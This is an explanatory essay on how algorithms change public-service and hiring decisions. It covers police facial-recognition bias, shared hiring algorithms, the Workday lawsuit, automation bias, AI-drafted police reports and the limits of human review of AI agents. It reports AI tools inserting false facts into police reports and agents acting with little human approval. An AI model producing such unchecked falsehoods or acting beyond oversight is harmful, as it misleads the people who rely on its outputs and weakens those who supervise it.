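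A higher threshold reduces wrong matches but increases missed ones. At 0.9 the software returned no wrong matches, but it found the right person in 92% of the searches where that person was in the database, down from 99%. At this setting it found 99% of Asian men and 83% of Black men. A missed match may harm the victim of the crime, though not the suspect.

Wrong matches harm people whose photographs are already in the database. These people usually belong to the same group as the person in the picture, so which groups are harmed depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory calculated who would be the top wrong match if the people searched for had the same demographic mix as those recently arrested, using a looser threshold of 0.7. White men made up 69% of those arrested but 29% of the wrong matches. Asian men made up 7% of those arrested and 27% of the wrong matches, and Black women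 1% and 9%. These figures are illustrative, because the real database does not hold equal numbers from each group.

### What the police changed

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold enough to greatly reduce the bias, but reversed the decision a month later after forces complained about losing leads. With the higher threshold, the share of searches that produced a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%, according to documents obtained by Wilding and Boffey (*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*).

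The documents describe the fall in potential matches as a serious loss of effectiveness, but it was a loss only if the missing matches were correct. They may have been, since security footage is much poorer than the laboratory's pictures and correct matches may score low. To find out, the police would have had to follow up a sample of the missing matches.

The public learned of the bias in December 2025. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) announced that the department had bought a new algorithm, which can run at settings with no significant difference between groups, and that police had reissued their training and guidance. It stressed that a trained operator and an investigating officer must look at every match and seek other evidence. The laboratory's test had not included that human check. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful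 Arrests* (2026), the police inspectorate reported in November 2026 that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead.

By November 2025, no British force had reported a wrongful arrest from these searches. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC, 2025) attributed the lack of evidence of harm more to luck than to design. Nobody knows how many people the police questioned because of a wrong match. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests by March 2026, mostly of Black people.

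### Five employers and 10,000 applicants

Errors can also coincide across organisations. Suppose 10,000 qualified people each apply to the same five employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 30% of them. That makes 3,000 wrongful rejections per employer and 15,000 in all. If the employers judge independently, the chance that all five reject the same person is 0.3 multiplied by itself five times, or 0.243%. If they all use one algorithm that gives each applicant the same result everywhere, anyone whom one employer rejects is rejected by the rest:

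| Wrongful rejections per person | Independent errors | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,681 | 7,000 |
| One | 3,601 | 0 |
| Two | 3,087 | 0 |
| Three | 1,323 | 0 |
| Four | 284 | 0 |
| All five | 24 | 3,000 |
| Total rejections | 15,000 | 15,000 |

An auditor who examined any one employer would find the same 30% error rate whether the errors were independent or shared across employers. But shared errors shut 3,000 people out of every job, compared with 24 when errors are independent. Shared errors also benefit some people, since 7,000 people get five offers, up from 1,681 people with independent errors, although each person can accept only one.

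The number of applicants who fail everywhere also rises when only some employers share an algorithm. If three of the five employers share one and the other two judge for themselves, each applicant faces three independent judgements, and about 270 people fail all three. If four employers share it, 900 people fail at all five.

Real recruiters' errors are not independent either. Many recruiters distrust a gap in a CV, and members of a group can face prejudice at one employer after another. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies. Applicants with distinctively Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to hear back. The companies differed widely, and the worst fifth accounted for nearly half of the lost replies. Black applicants therefore faced a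 common disadvantage, but they could partly escape it by applying elsewhere. If all the companies used a single screening tool with the average company's bias, the average disadvantage would stay the same, but applying elsewhere would no longer help applicants escape it.

### When a more accurate algorithm lowers quality

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that a shared algorithm may not be worthwhile even if it judges people better than recruiters do. "Monoculture" is their word for many organisations relying on the same algorithm, by analogy with farmers who all plant the same crop.

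In their model, two employers each hire one person, in random order. Each ranks the applicants imperfectly and hires the highest-ranked person still available. An employer can use its own recruiter, whose errors are independent of the other employer's, or an algorithm that gives both employers the same ranking.

Consider three applicants who are worth 10, 5 and 0 to an employer. Rankings with more pairs in the wrong order are less likely. With a recruiter, each pair in the wrong order makes a ranking half as likely, and with the algorithm 0.46 times as likely, so the algorithm is slightly more accurate. The average results are:

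| | Two recruiters | One shared algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Best applicant ranked first | 57% | 60% |
| Value to the employer that hires first | 7.14 | 7.36 |
| Value to the employer that hires second | 5.27 | 5.00 |
| Total | 12.41 | 12.36 |

The employer that hires first gains from the better ranking, but in this case the employer that hires second loses more than the first one gains. The second employer takes the next name on the same list, which may contain errors, whereas its own recruiter would have judged the candidates independently.

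The employers would adopt the algorithm anyway. When both use recruiters, each averages 6.21 over the two hiring orders. If one employer switches to the algorithm, its average rises to 6.38 and its rival's falls to 6.14. The rival can then raise its average to 6.18 by switching too, which leaves both at 6.18, slightly worse off than when they started. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under fairly general conditions, there is always an algorithm more accurate than the recruiters that produces this result.

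The loss in the example is less than 0.5%, and it disappears once the algorithm ranks the best applicant first about 61% of the time, so a much better algorithm is worth sharing. But the theorem shows that a tool can improve each employer's choices when tested alone without improving hiring when everyone buys it, contrary to a common inference.

### Is it unfair to the people shut out?

Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that an arbitrary rejection by one employer usually wrongs nobody. A private employer doesn't owe an applicant any particular job, and a manager who rejects people over a typeface does limited damage as long as other managers have different quirks. But if an algorithm picks up a meaningless pattern from its training data, and that pattern decides applications across a whole field, some people lose access to a wide range of opportunities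 for no good reason. Creel and Hellman locate the moral problem in this exclusion.

The argument does not apply to people who are rejected everywhere for a good reason, such as a pilot with poor eyesight who fails every airline's eye test. The argument also needs to explain how many rejections are too many, because an applicant with 50 other possible employers has a weaker complaint than someone whose whole trade uses the same tool.

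Creel and Hellman suggest adding some randomness to such algorithms, so that the errors do not always fall on the same people. In the five-employer example, there would still be 15,000 wrongful rejections, but they would be spread across more applicants. A criterion that has nothing to do with the work is no more respectful to applicants than chance, and it can count against them again in their next application, though some may still find it insulting to lose a job to chance.

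### When shared screening is harmless or helpful

The five-employer example leaves out the number of jobs. If employers have a fixed number of vacancies, a person wrongly rejected everywhere leaves a place for someone else, and total employment does not fall. Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg studied this in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2024), using a model in which many employers and applicants choose each other.

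Researchers have found that shared screening gives more applicants their first choice of employer. If equally popular employers use the same scores, they end up with the same cut-off, so a person who passes it can choose any of them. With independent screening, a good applicant may be rejected by her first choice and accepted by her third. Shared scores also make the outcome depend less on how many applications people send. Independent errors favour those with the time and money to apply to 50 employers, because each application is another chance of a mistake in their favour.

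Employers generally hire less suitable people under shared screening, though that depends on the kind of errors employers make. In *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets* (2024), Peng and Garg show that when very large errors are rare enough, a market with many independent employers selects almost exactly the best applicants, because the errors cancel out. When large overestimates are common, each additional employer gives every weak applicant another chance at a very high score. In a very large market, independent employers then do no better than choosing at random, so shared screening would do better.

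A shared tool does least harm when vacancies are fixed, applicants care a great deal about which employer they get, and the recruiters it replaces either are much less accurate than the tool or make wild mistakes. It does most harm to a qualified person whom it misjudges, and that person's position is the same in every version of the model. Fixed vacancies also describe welfare and credit poorly, because wrongly refusing one person need not give anyone else a place.

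### Different language models, similar mistakes

Employers could try to avoid monoculture by buying from different companies. Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg tested whether that works for language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). They compared more than 350 models using two public sets of test results and a CV-screening task. On one set, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models picking at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time.

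Models from the same company or with the same design had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. When the researchers simulated a labour market in which employers screened with these models, the results matched the theoretical predictions about monoculture.

*Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that models' errors become more similar as the models improve, even after adjusting for the fact that accurate models agree more often simply because both are right. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) found that different models also give similar answers to open-ended questions with no single right answer. When asked for a metaphor about time, most compared it to a river or a weaver.

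Better models make fewer mistakes, so the number of people shut out can fall even as the remaining errors overlap more. If five employers each wrongly rejected 5% of the 10,000 applicants and their errors overlapped completely, all five would reject the same 500 people. That is far fewer than 3,000, but still about 20 times the 24 whom independent recruiters with a 30% error rate would shut out. All these measurements cover models from 2025 or earlier, so an employer using newer ones would have to measure the overlap again.

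### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use software from Workday, a large supplier of recruitment systems. All of them turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday in a federal court in California, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

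Workday argued that its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday may be acting as the employers' agent, because the employers had allegedly given it the job of rejecting applicants. She reasoned that companies could otherwise escape discrimination law by passing such work to a supplier. In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed as a collective action, which other people over 40 may join if they applied through the platform since September 2020. Two months later she extended it to applicants screened with HiredScore, a product Workday had since acquired.

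These rulings concerned who can be sued and who can join the lawsuit, and did not decide whether the software discriminates. A shared error could explain Mobley's long run of rejections, but so could strong competition for the jobs or recruiters who each had their own reasons.

The case is more informative about scale. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period, and that the collective could include hundreds of millions of people. The 1.1 billion includes applications that a recruiter read and declined, so it does not measure how many the algorithms rejected. Employers also choose which features to use and how to set them, so errors are less uniform than in the five-employer example. Even so, a fault in one of these features that affected older applicants could reach more of them than any single employer could.

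### Are consistent errors easier to fix?

The economist Sendhil Mullainathan gave the best-known reply to these worries in a 2019 New York Times article, *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*. He had worked on two studies of racial bias. One sent out thousands of fictitious CVs and detected discrimination by recruiters, but offered no obvious way to change their behaviour. The other found that an algorithm used by American hospitals underestimated how ill Black patients were, because it used the predicted cost of care as a measure of illness. He and his colleagues could examine the algorithm's output directly, and they worked with the manufacturer on a correction.

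The reply is right about detection, because an auditor can run the same file through a program twice with one detail changed, as the journalists did in Rotterdam, and nobody can do that with a caseworker who remembers the first file. Correction can also be quick. Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* describes a force that stopped using its live facial recognition cameras over possible bias, worked with the supplier on the software, and revised its procedures before starting again.

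The national face-search system shows that correcting a bias takes more than a way to measure and reduce it. The police had a precise measurement of the bias and a setting that reduced it, but they abandoned the setting within a month. Ministers knew about the bias by October 2024, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The data protection regulator found out more than a year later and complained about the delay in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* points out that the supplier had meanwhile released better versions. Muncaster's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the regulator was still pressing police to check accuracy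 and reduce the risk of bias.

Improvements also don't always reach the people who need them most. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Toups and colleagues followed commercial systems for recognising speech, images and text over three years. Individual systems improved, but rarely on the cases that every system got wrong.

Shared errors in hiring are also harder to detect. When recruiters disagree, one employer may hire a person whom four others rejected, and her success shows that the four were mistaken. If all five use the same algorithm and it rejects her, she never gets the chance to prove it wrong. An employer can get some evidence of such mistakes by interviewing a small random sample of the people its software rejects, but this takes up some of the recruiters' time that the software was supposed to save.

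## What happens to the people left to check the system

Organisations often answer worries about a system's errors by saying that a person still makes the final decision. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions said this about its model for benefit advances, and the Home Office stressed human checks on face searches. On this argument, the system is only a tool and the task has not changed.

This would be a good argument if that person did the same work as before. Suppose a caseworker spends half an hour on each file and decides 16 a day. Her office then buys a system that recommends decisions, and expects her to approve or reject 80 a day, which leaves six minutes for each. Her name is still on every decision, but she no longer has time to read the files. If she still took half an hour to check each recommendation, the office would save nothing.

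### Why checking is harder than deciding

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in factories and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She observed that designers automate a process because they think its operators are unreliable, and then rely on the same operators to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

People who only watch a system lose the skills they need to take over, because those skills fade without practice. They also know less about what is going on. Operators who ran a plant by hand would arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who steps in suddenly has to act on very little information. Even highly motivated people cannot watch for rare events effectively for more than about half an hour. And if a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator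 has no obvious basis for overruling it.

Unlike a plant operator, a caseworker can usually stop and think. But she may see a score where she used to hear the claimant's explanation, and she gets less practice at reaching her own conclusions. She also has reasons to agree with the system. Agreeing takes one click, while disagreeing may require a written explanation, and she may take all the blame if she overrules the system and is wrong.

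Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it enough. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in a 1999 experiment with students on a simple flight simulator. Some students had a computer aid that was usually right but did not report six events that the instruments showed. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97% of these events, and students with it to only 59%.

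Experts are vulnerable too. In a 2023 study led by Thomas Dratsch, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong on purpose:

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Most | 82% | 46% |

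Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right, but it more than doubled the chance of resisting a wrong one. If an organisation automates the work that gives staff this experience, it may lose its best reviewers within a generation. Skills may fade much sooner. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* examined colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish clinics. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of them before the clinics introduced an AI aid and in 22.4% afterwards, though other changes at the clinics could explain part of the drop.

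### How discretion moves to designers

The political scientist Michael Lipsky used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for police officers, teachers and welfare workers, whose everyday judgements largely determine what a public policy means in practice. Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis argued in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002) that computers were shifting this power to the people who turned the law into code. They studied student grants and traffic fines in the Netherlands, where officials at first decided individual cases. Later, officials entered data into on-screen forms that limited the answers they could give. Eventually, software handled nearly every case from start to finish.

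*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) associates this shift with systems that use hand-written rules. Designers of machine-learned systems exercise similar discretion when they choose the target variable, the training data and the score that triggers an investigation.

Moving discretion to designers can make decisions more consistent and easier for a court to examine. But designers make their choices before seeing any of the cases, and those choices can look too technical to need public debate.

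The shift also weakens the claim that a person still decides. In Rotterdam, the fraud model's ranking determined which welfare recipients' files an official would read. She could clear someone ranked high, but she had no reason to look at someone ranked low.

### Choosing candidates with biased advice

Researchers at the University of Washington tested whether people correct a biased system when they have the final say over whom to interview. For *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson, Aylin Caliskan and colleagues recruited 528 people online to screen candidates for 16 occupations. In each round, a participant read a job description and five CVs and picked three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men with equivalent qualifications. The fifth was unqualified, which helped disguise the experiment's purpose. The researchers wrote the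 AI recommendations themselves to control the bias.

Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no advice or unbiased advice. When the advice favoured one race, they chose the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time. They followed the bias whichever race it favoured, and some were influenced even though they thought the advice was poor.

Taking an implicit association test first helped a little. Participants who took this timed sorting exercise, which is meant to reveal unconscious associations between race and status, were 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the racial stereotype for the job.

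The experiment probably overstates how far recruiters would follow bad advice about candidates who clearly differ in quality. Its main candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by letting the system choose between them, and they did not have to work with the people they chose. But discrimination often occurs in close decisions like these. The system's bias is also realistic, since *BiasLab* (2026) cites an earlier study in which language models favoured CVs with white-associated names in 85% of cases.

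### Arrests after a facial recognition match

American police forces commonly describe a facial recognition match as a lead that officers must investigate. In June 2026, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reported over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology. The true number is probably higher, because a case usually becomes public only if the person sues or a journalist investigates. Nobody can calculate an error rate from this count without knowing how many searches led to arrests.

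More cases have emerged since. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) describes a woman who spent six months in jail. Her lawsuit alleges that police in North Dakota treated a facial recognition match alone as sufficient grounds for arrest. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) attributes arrests in Florida to the same mistake.

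In January 2025, The Washington Post examined eight wrongful arrests and found that police could have ruled out most of the suspects with basic steps such as checking alibis, comparing tattoos, or following up DNA and fingerprint evidence. In 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although nobody had described the carjacker as pregnant.

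Even when officers make a further check, it may not be independent of the software. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 for stealing watches after a facial recognition search matched a frame of shop video with his old driving licence photograph. Before the arrest, a security contractor had picked him from six photographs, but the contractor had only watched the video and had not seen the theft. A search through millions of photographs finds the faces most like the thief's. If it returns the wrong man, he will look like the thief, so a witness may well choose him too. Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a match, or because of a photo line-up that directly follows one.

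This software changes the order of an investigation. Without it, a detective who has only a blurry picture must find a name, and the search tends to produce other evidence, such as who was nearby or who had sold the stolen goods. The software supplies a name first, so detectives have to look for that evidence after they already have a suspect. A careful detective can still use it safely, and police arrested innocent people on weak evidence long before it existed.

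### When AI drafts the police report

Draft One, made by the body-camera company Axon, transcribes the audio from an officer's camera and uses a language model to draft the report. The officer edits the draft, fills in gaps and signs it. *AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026) says that hundreds of American police departments use it, and that in a trial in Warren, Michigan, officers had to write as little as 10% of the narrative themselves.

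Software that drafts a police report does more than clerical work, because the report is also the officer's own account of what happened. It can include things a microphone misses, such as a smell of alcohol or a hand moving towards a pocket. Prosecutors use it to decide on charges, and because nearly all convictions come from guilty pleas, it is often the main account that anyone considers. If a case goes to trial, the defence can compare the report with the officer's testimony. A contradiction may suggest that the officer has forgotten or lied, but it is much weaker evidence of either if software wrote that part of the report.

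Ferguson (2025), in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, contrasts a narrow view of the police report, as a tool for processing a case, with a broader view of it as a way to hold police to account. Automatic drafting is easier to defend on the narrow view.

Reading a draft can also change what people remember. In *Reducing the Impact of AI-Generated Misinformation on Memory and Perception*, 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated report about it. Errors in the report made their memories less accurate. The participants had only read about the incident, so the effect may differ for officers who were there.

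Plausible errors are more dangerous than strange ones, which are easier to catch. Techdirt reports that a draft police report in Heber City, Utah, said an officer had turned into a frog, because a Disney film was playing in the background. Fradella and White describe a more plausible error from a test in Australia, where Draft One wrote that someone with a hidden firearm had threatened a woman's life, although she had told police there were no threats.

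### The trial that found no time saved

Axon promoted Draft One with an officer's estimate that it cut report-writing time by 82%. Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024), in *No Man's Hand*, tested this claim with the police in Manchester, New Hampshire. They randomly assigned 42 officers to use the tool and 43 to write as usual, and timed 755 reports from when an officer opened the form until it was submitted.

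They found no significant time saving. Among the 732 reports that took less than four hours, officers without the tool averaged about 51 minutes, and officers with it took about two minutes longer. Allowing for chance, the true effect on these reports could plausibly range from six minutes saved to ten minutes lost, and even a six-minute saving is far below 82%.

The officers still had to enter data about every person and piece of property involved, and many already used templates for common offences. They also had to check the drafts. EFF reports that police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped the tool after a three-month trial because reviewing the text reduced the time saved by generating it. The Manchester trial used a 2024 version built on GPT-4. Newer models may write better drafts, but officers would still have to enter the data.

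Officers in Manchester nevertheless felt more efficient. Matthew Barter, a police lieutenant who helped run the trial, told Proof News that the tool left officers with "a lot less thinking to do". But some of that thinking was recalling what happened.

In a second study, 92 sergeants and more senior officers rated 80 reports, 20 of which came from Draft One. According to the ACLU, they could not tell which reports AI had drafted. They rated the AI-drafted reports lower for accuracy, by enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th, but were just as willing to approve them. The difference in accuracy ratings was only modestly significant, and the researchers also measured several other qualities, so the study needs repeating. If the difference is real, supervisors noticed a weakness but did not act on it.

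### Prosecutors' objections and California's law

In September 2024 the prosecutor's office in King County, which includes Seattle, told police that it would not accept reports written with AI. It was the first American prosecutor's office to announce this publicly, according to Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025).

FOX 13 Seattle's *Seattle Office of Police Accountability recommends SPD develop policy around AI use* reprints the memo, which describes an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who was not at the scene. A busy reviewer could easily miss such an error. Officers certify their reports under penalty of perjury, so a missed error could damage both the case and the officer's credibility. Because Draft One did not keep its original draft, an officer would have no way to prove that the software had made the error.

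Other prosecutors have been less strict. The prosecutor in Wayne County, which includes Detroit, urged caution (Jones, 2026, *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*). The Maricopa County Attorney's Office in Arizona warned police about disclosing AI use (Grigg, 2026, *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*).

California's SB 524 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers software that drafts reports from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, as AWAttorneys' *SB 524* explains. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the report must name the AI program and state that AI wrote all or part of it, the officer must sign to confirm that the facts are true, and the agency must keep the first draft. CalMatters adds that a draft does not count as the officer's statement, and that agencies must record who used the software.

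Keeping the first draft addresses the King County office's complaint about proof. It would also let a police department count the errors officers correct and, by comparing final reports with the recordings, the errors they miss. The signature helps less, because it makes officers responsible for errors without making the errors easier to see. The law could have required officers to record their own account before reading the draft, to protect their memory.

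### Ben Green's case against oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. Some forbid decisions made by software alone, while others require that staff can overrule the software or that their involvement is "meaningful". Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies make matters worse by giving agencies a reason to adopt systems that would otherwise look unacceptable.

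Part of the evidence comes from a 2019 experiment that Green ran with Yiling Chen, in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend or miss court. Those who saw an algorithm's risk score made worse predictions than the algorithm did alone, and could not judge how accurate it was. The score also raised their risk estimates more for Black defendants than for white ones.

A policy of this kind can also shift blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system's failure, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, warn that blaming the person can protect a faulty system from scrutiny and keep it in use. In *The Ironies of Automation Law*, the legal scholar Meg Jones (2015) found across five case studies that laws that simply insert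 or remove a person tend to undermine the values they are meant to protect.

Green proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that their staff can oversee it, and submit the justification and the evidence to public review. The burden of proof would then fall on the agency. Currently, an agency can name a reviewer and leave others to show that the review does not work. Green does not conclude that agencies should remove the reviewers.

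### When review improves decisions

The obvious reply to Green is that poor review may still be better than none, because Michigan's fraud findings were wrong less often when staff had some involvement.

Better evidence comes from the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software gives each call a risk score and staff decide whether to investigate. For a time, a fault made some of the scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues showed in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, although they did not know about the fault. A 2022 study led by Hao-Fei Cheng found that the county's investigation rates for reports about Black and white children would have differed by 20% if staff had always followed the software, but differed by 9% with staff making the decisions.

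It helped that these workers had heard or read the caller's allegations, which the score did not take into account, and that they had real authority to disagree with it. Chiodo and colleagues cite four conditions for effective oversight: the reviewer must understand the system, be able to act on her own judgement, have the power to intervene, and share the aims of the oversight. The Arkansas nurses who could not change the care hours an algorithm set did not have the power to intervene, however well they knew their patients.

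The design of the review also affects how many errors people catch. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that people accepted fewer wrong recommendations when they had to decide for themselves first, or wait before seeing the system's answer. Participants liked these designs least, so a company that chooses software by user satisfaction may reject them. In the police-report memory experiment, actively looking for errors or watching the camera footage largely prevented the harm. Draft One can also insert errors on purpose for officers to find, which keeps them alert, though Bainbridge warned that artificial failures could make operators distrust a system.

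Review does not always improve accuracy, even when people try hard. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results when people were better than the AI at the task, and to worsen them when the AI was better. As systems improve, a reviewer who often overrules them may therefore lower average accuracy. She can still catch rare but serious mistakes and listen to people who object, so lower average accuracy is not a decisive reason to remove her. But an agency should decide which of these jobs it wants her to do, because each requires different information and a different workload.

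Green is right that naming a reviewer does not prove that oversight works, but the Allegheny evidence undermines any general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms. An agency can test how well its staff oversee a system by mixing files with known errors into their normal workload and counting how many of the errors they catch.

### Supervising agents that handle the whole case

A scoring system leaves most of the work to staff, but an AI agent can read a benefit claim, request bank records, write to the claimant, calculate the payment and issue it. The supervisor then has to review a long series of actions, some of which have already affected the claimant.

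Small error rates add up over such a series. An agent that takes 20 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time will complete about 82% of cases without a mistake (0.99²⁰), if the errors are independent. A supervisor who sees only the final letter may not notice that step 4 went wrong. She may also rely on the agent's summary, but if the agent misread a payslip, the summary will probably repeat the error. A recruiter who judges an applicant from the transcript of an AI-led job interview faces the same problem.

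The agent could stop for approval at every step. Chiodo and colleagues argue that people have more influence, and learn more about how a system reached a result, when it consults them repeatedly than when it asks for one approval at the end. But people may stop reading the requests if there are too many. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) found that new users of its coding agent let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests they were still paying attention. But programmers can often test the result within minutes, while a caseworker may not learn for months that an agent wrongly stopped someone's benefit.

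It makes more sense to require approval before the steps that are hardest to undo, such as stopping a payment or accusing someone of fraud, and to show the supervisor the original documents at that point. To keep plant operators in practice, Bainbridge advised letting them run the process by hand for a short period in each shift. An agency could likewise have its caseworkers decide one case in 20 from the beginning, without seeing the agent's answer. They would keep their skills, and the agency could compare their decisions with the agent's.

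## When the assumption holds and how to show it

Some replacements do leave a task much as it was. Suppose a council receives 2,000 paper applications for bus passes each week. Clerks type them into a database, and another team decides who gets a pass. The council then buys software that reads the forms and fills in the same database. Five things make this replacement fairly safe:

- The software works from the same forms as the clerks did.
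- Anyone can check an entry by comparing it with the form.
- The council handles about as many forms as before.
- An entry has the same consequences as before, because the other team still makes the decisions.
- An applicant can still get a mistake corrected by phoning the office, where staff can look up the form.

Robodebt failed on all five counts. It used less evidence than officers had, produced answers that nobody checked, covered far more people, turned unexplained mismatches into debts and made mistakes harder to correct.

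Even for transcription, the assumption needs to be tested. A clerk who sees "please ring my daughter, I can't read this" in the margin of a form may pass the message on, while software that reads only the boxes will lose it. The errors may also look different. A tired clerk types "Nguyne", an obvious typo, but a language model might replace a rare surname with a common one that looks correct.

The council could have two people independently type a random sample of 500 forms and check the paper wherever they disagree. It could then compare this corrected sample with the software's entries and with the entries its clerks made in the ordinary way. Without the clerks' entries, the council would know how often the software is wrong but not whether it is wrong more often than the clerks were.

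### Information, validity and authority

*The Last Human Gate* sets three conditions for handing a review task to software. The software must have access to the information the rules require, or be allowed to request it or decline to decide. Its output must be good enough across the range of cases it will handle. The software must also have valid authority for whatever it does.

The information condition is that the inputs must distinguish cases that need different decisions, which is more exact than requiring "the same inputs". In one test, two versions of a project file contained 26 Word documents with identical text, but a separate data file recorded a different result for a supplier's background check, so one version should have been approved and the other sent back for changes. No person or program could have got both right from the Word documents alone. Robodebt had the same fault because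 it relied on yearly income totals, which do not show in which fortnights someone earned the money.

Validity covers the quality of both the answer and the record behind it. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the three language models tested, made the right decision in every review but did not cite its evidence in the required form in 5% of them. Only 77% of projects got through all their reviews without such a fault. Ordinary software that applied the written rules to the same facts passed all 1,700 reviews, so an organisation with explicit rules and clean data may not need a language model. The validity condition also rules out the common practice of removing difficult cases after the software fails on them and then reporting success on the rest.

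The five features of the bus-pass example should also include authority. A system could calculate debts accurately, at the old volume and with good appeals, and still have no legal basis for collecting them. The three conditions, meanwhile, do not require the volume or the routes for correction to stay the same. *The Last Human Gate* asks whether software can perform a function, but software can perform it well and still leave people with more mistakes and fewer ways to contest them.

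### An experiment with an AI interviewer

A job interview is harder to replace than typing because there is no original document to compare the result with, so an employer has to look at what happens afterwards. Jabarian and Henkel (2025) did this in *Voice AI in Firms* with a recruitment company that hires customer service workers in the Philippines for large American and European firms.

Between March and June 2025 the company received 70,884 applications and randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible ones to three groups. Human recruiters interviewed one group, an AI voice agent interviewed another, and applicants in the third could choose between the two. The agent followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and said at the start that it was an AI.

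The agent took over only the conversation. Every applicant who completed the interview then took a standardised test of language and analytical skills. A human recruiter reviewed the recording, the transcript and the test scores, and decided whether to make an offer.

| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 13,557 | 40,103 |
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
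| Started and stayed at least a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |
| Share of starters who stayed a month | 82% | 82% |

The first three differences are too large to be plausibly due to chance. The last row follows from the two above it. The gain from AI interviews came from more offers and more people starting work, but those who started were no more likely to stay. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* describes a 6% advantage in retention among people who started the job, but that figure applies to everyone who accepted an offer, including people who never started. Equal retention is a good result, because a less careful interviewer could have filled the extra places with people who soon left. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report no decline in the productivity of those hired, although *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) notes that this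 result is narrower than the others.

The agent covered a median of nine of the guide's 14 topics, compared with five for the recruiters, who more often ended an interview early when an applicant failed to meet a requirement. Yet 61% of the company's recruiters surveyed had predicted that the AI interviews would be of lower quality.

Among applicants who made a choice, 78% picked the AI. Convenience probably explains part of this, since the agent could call at any hour. Those who chose it had slightly lower test scores than those who chose a person. Only 14% of the applicants invited to take a survey completed it. They rated the two kinds of interview similarly overall, but found the AI less natural. Among those the AI interviewed, 3.3% reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% of those a recruiter interviewed.

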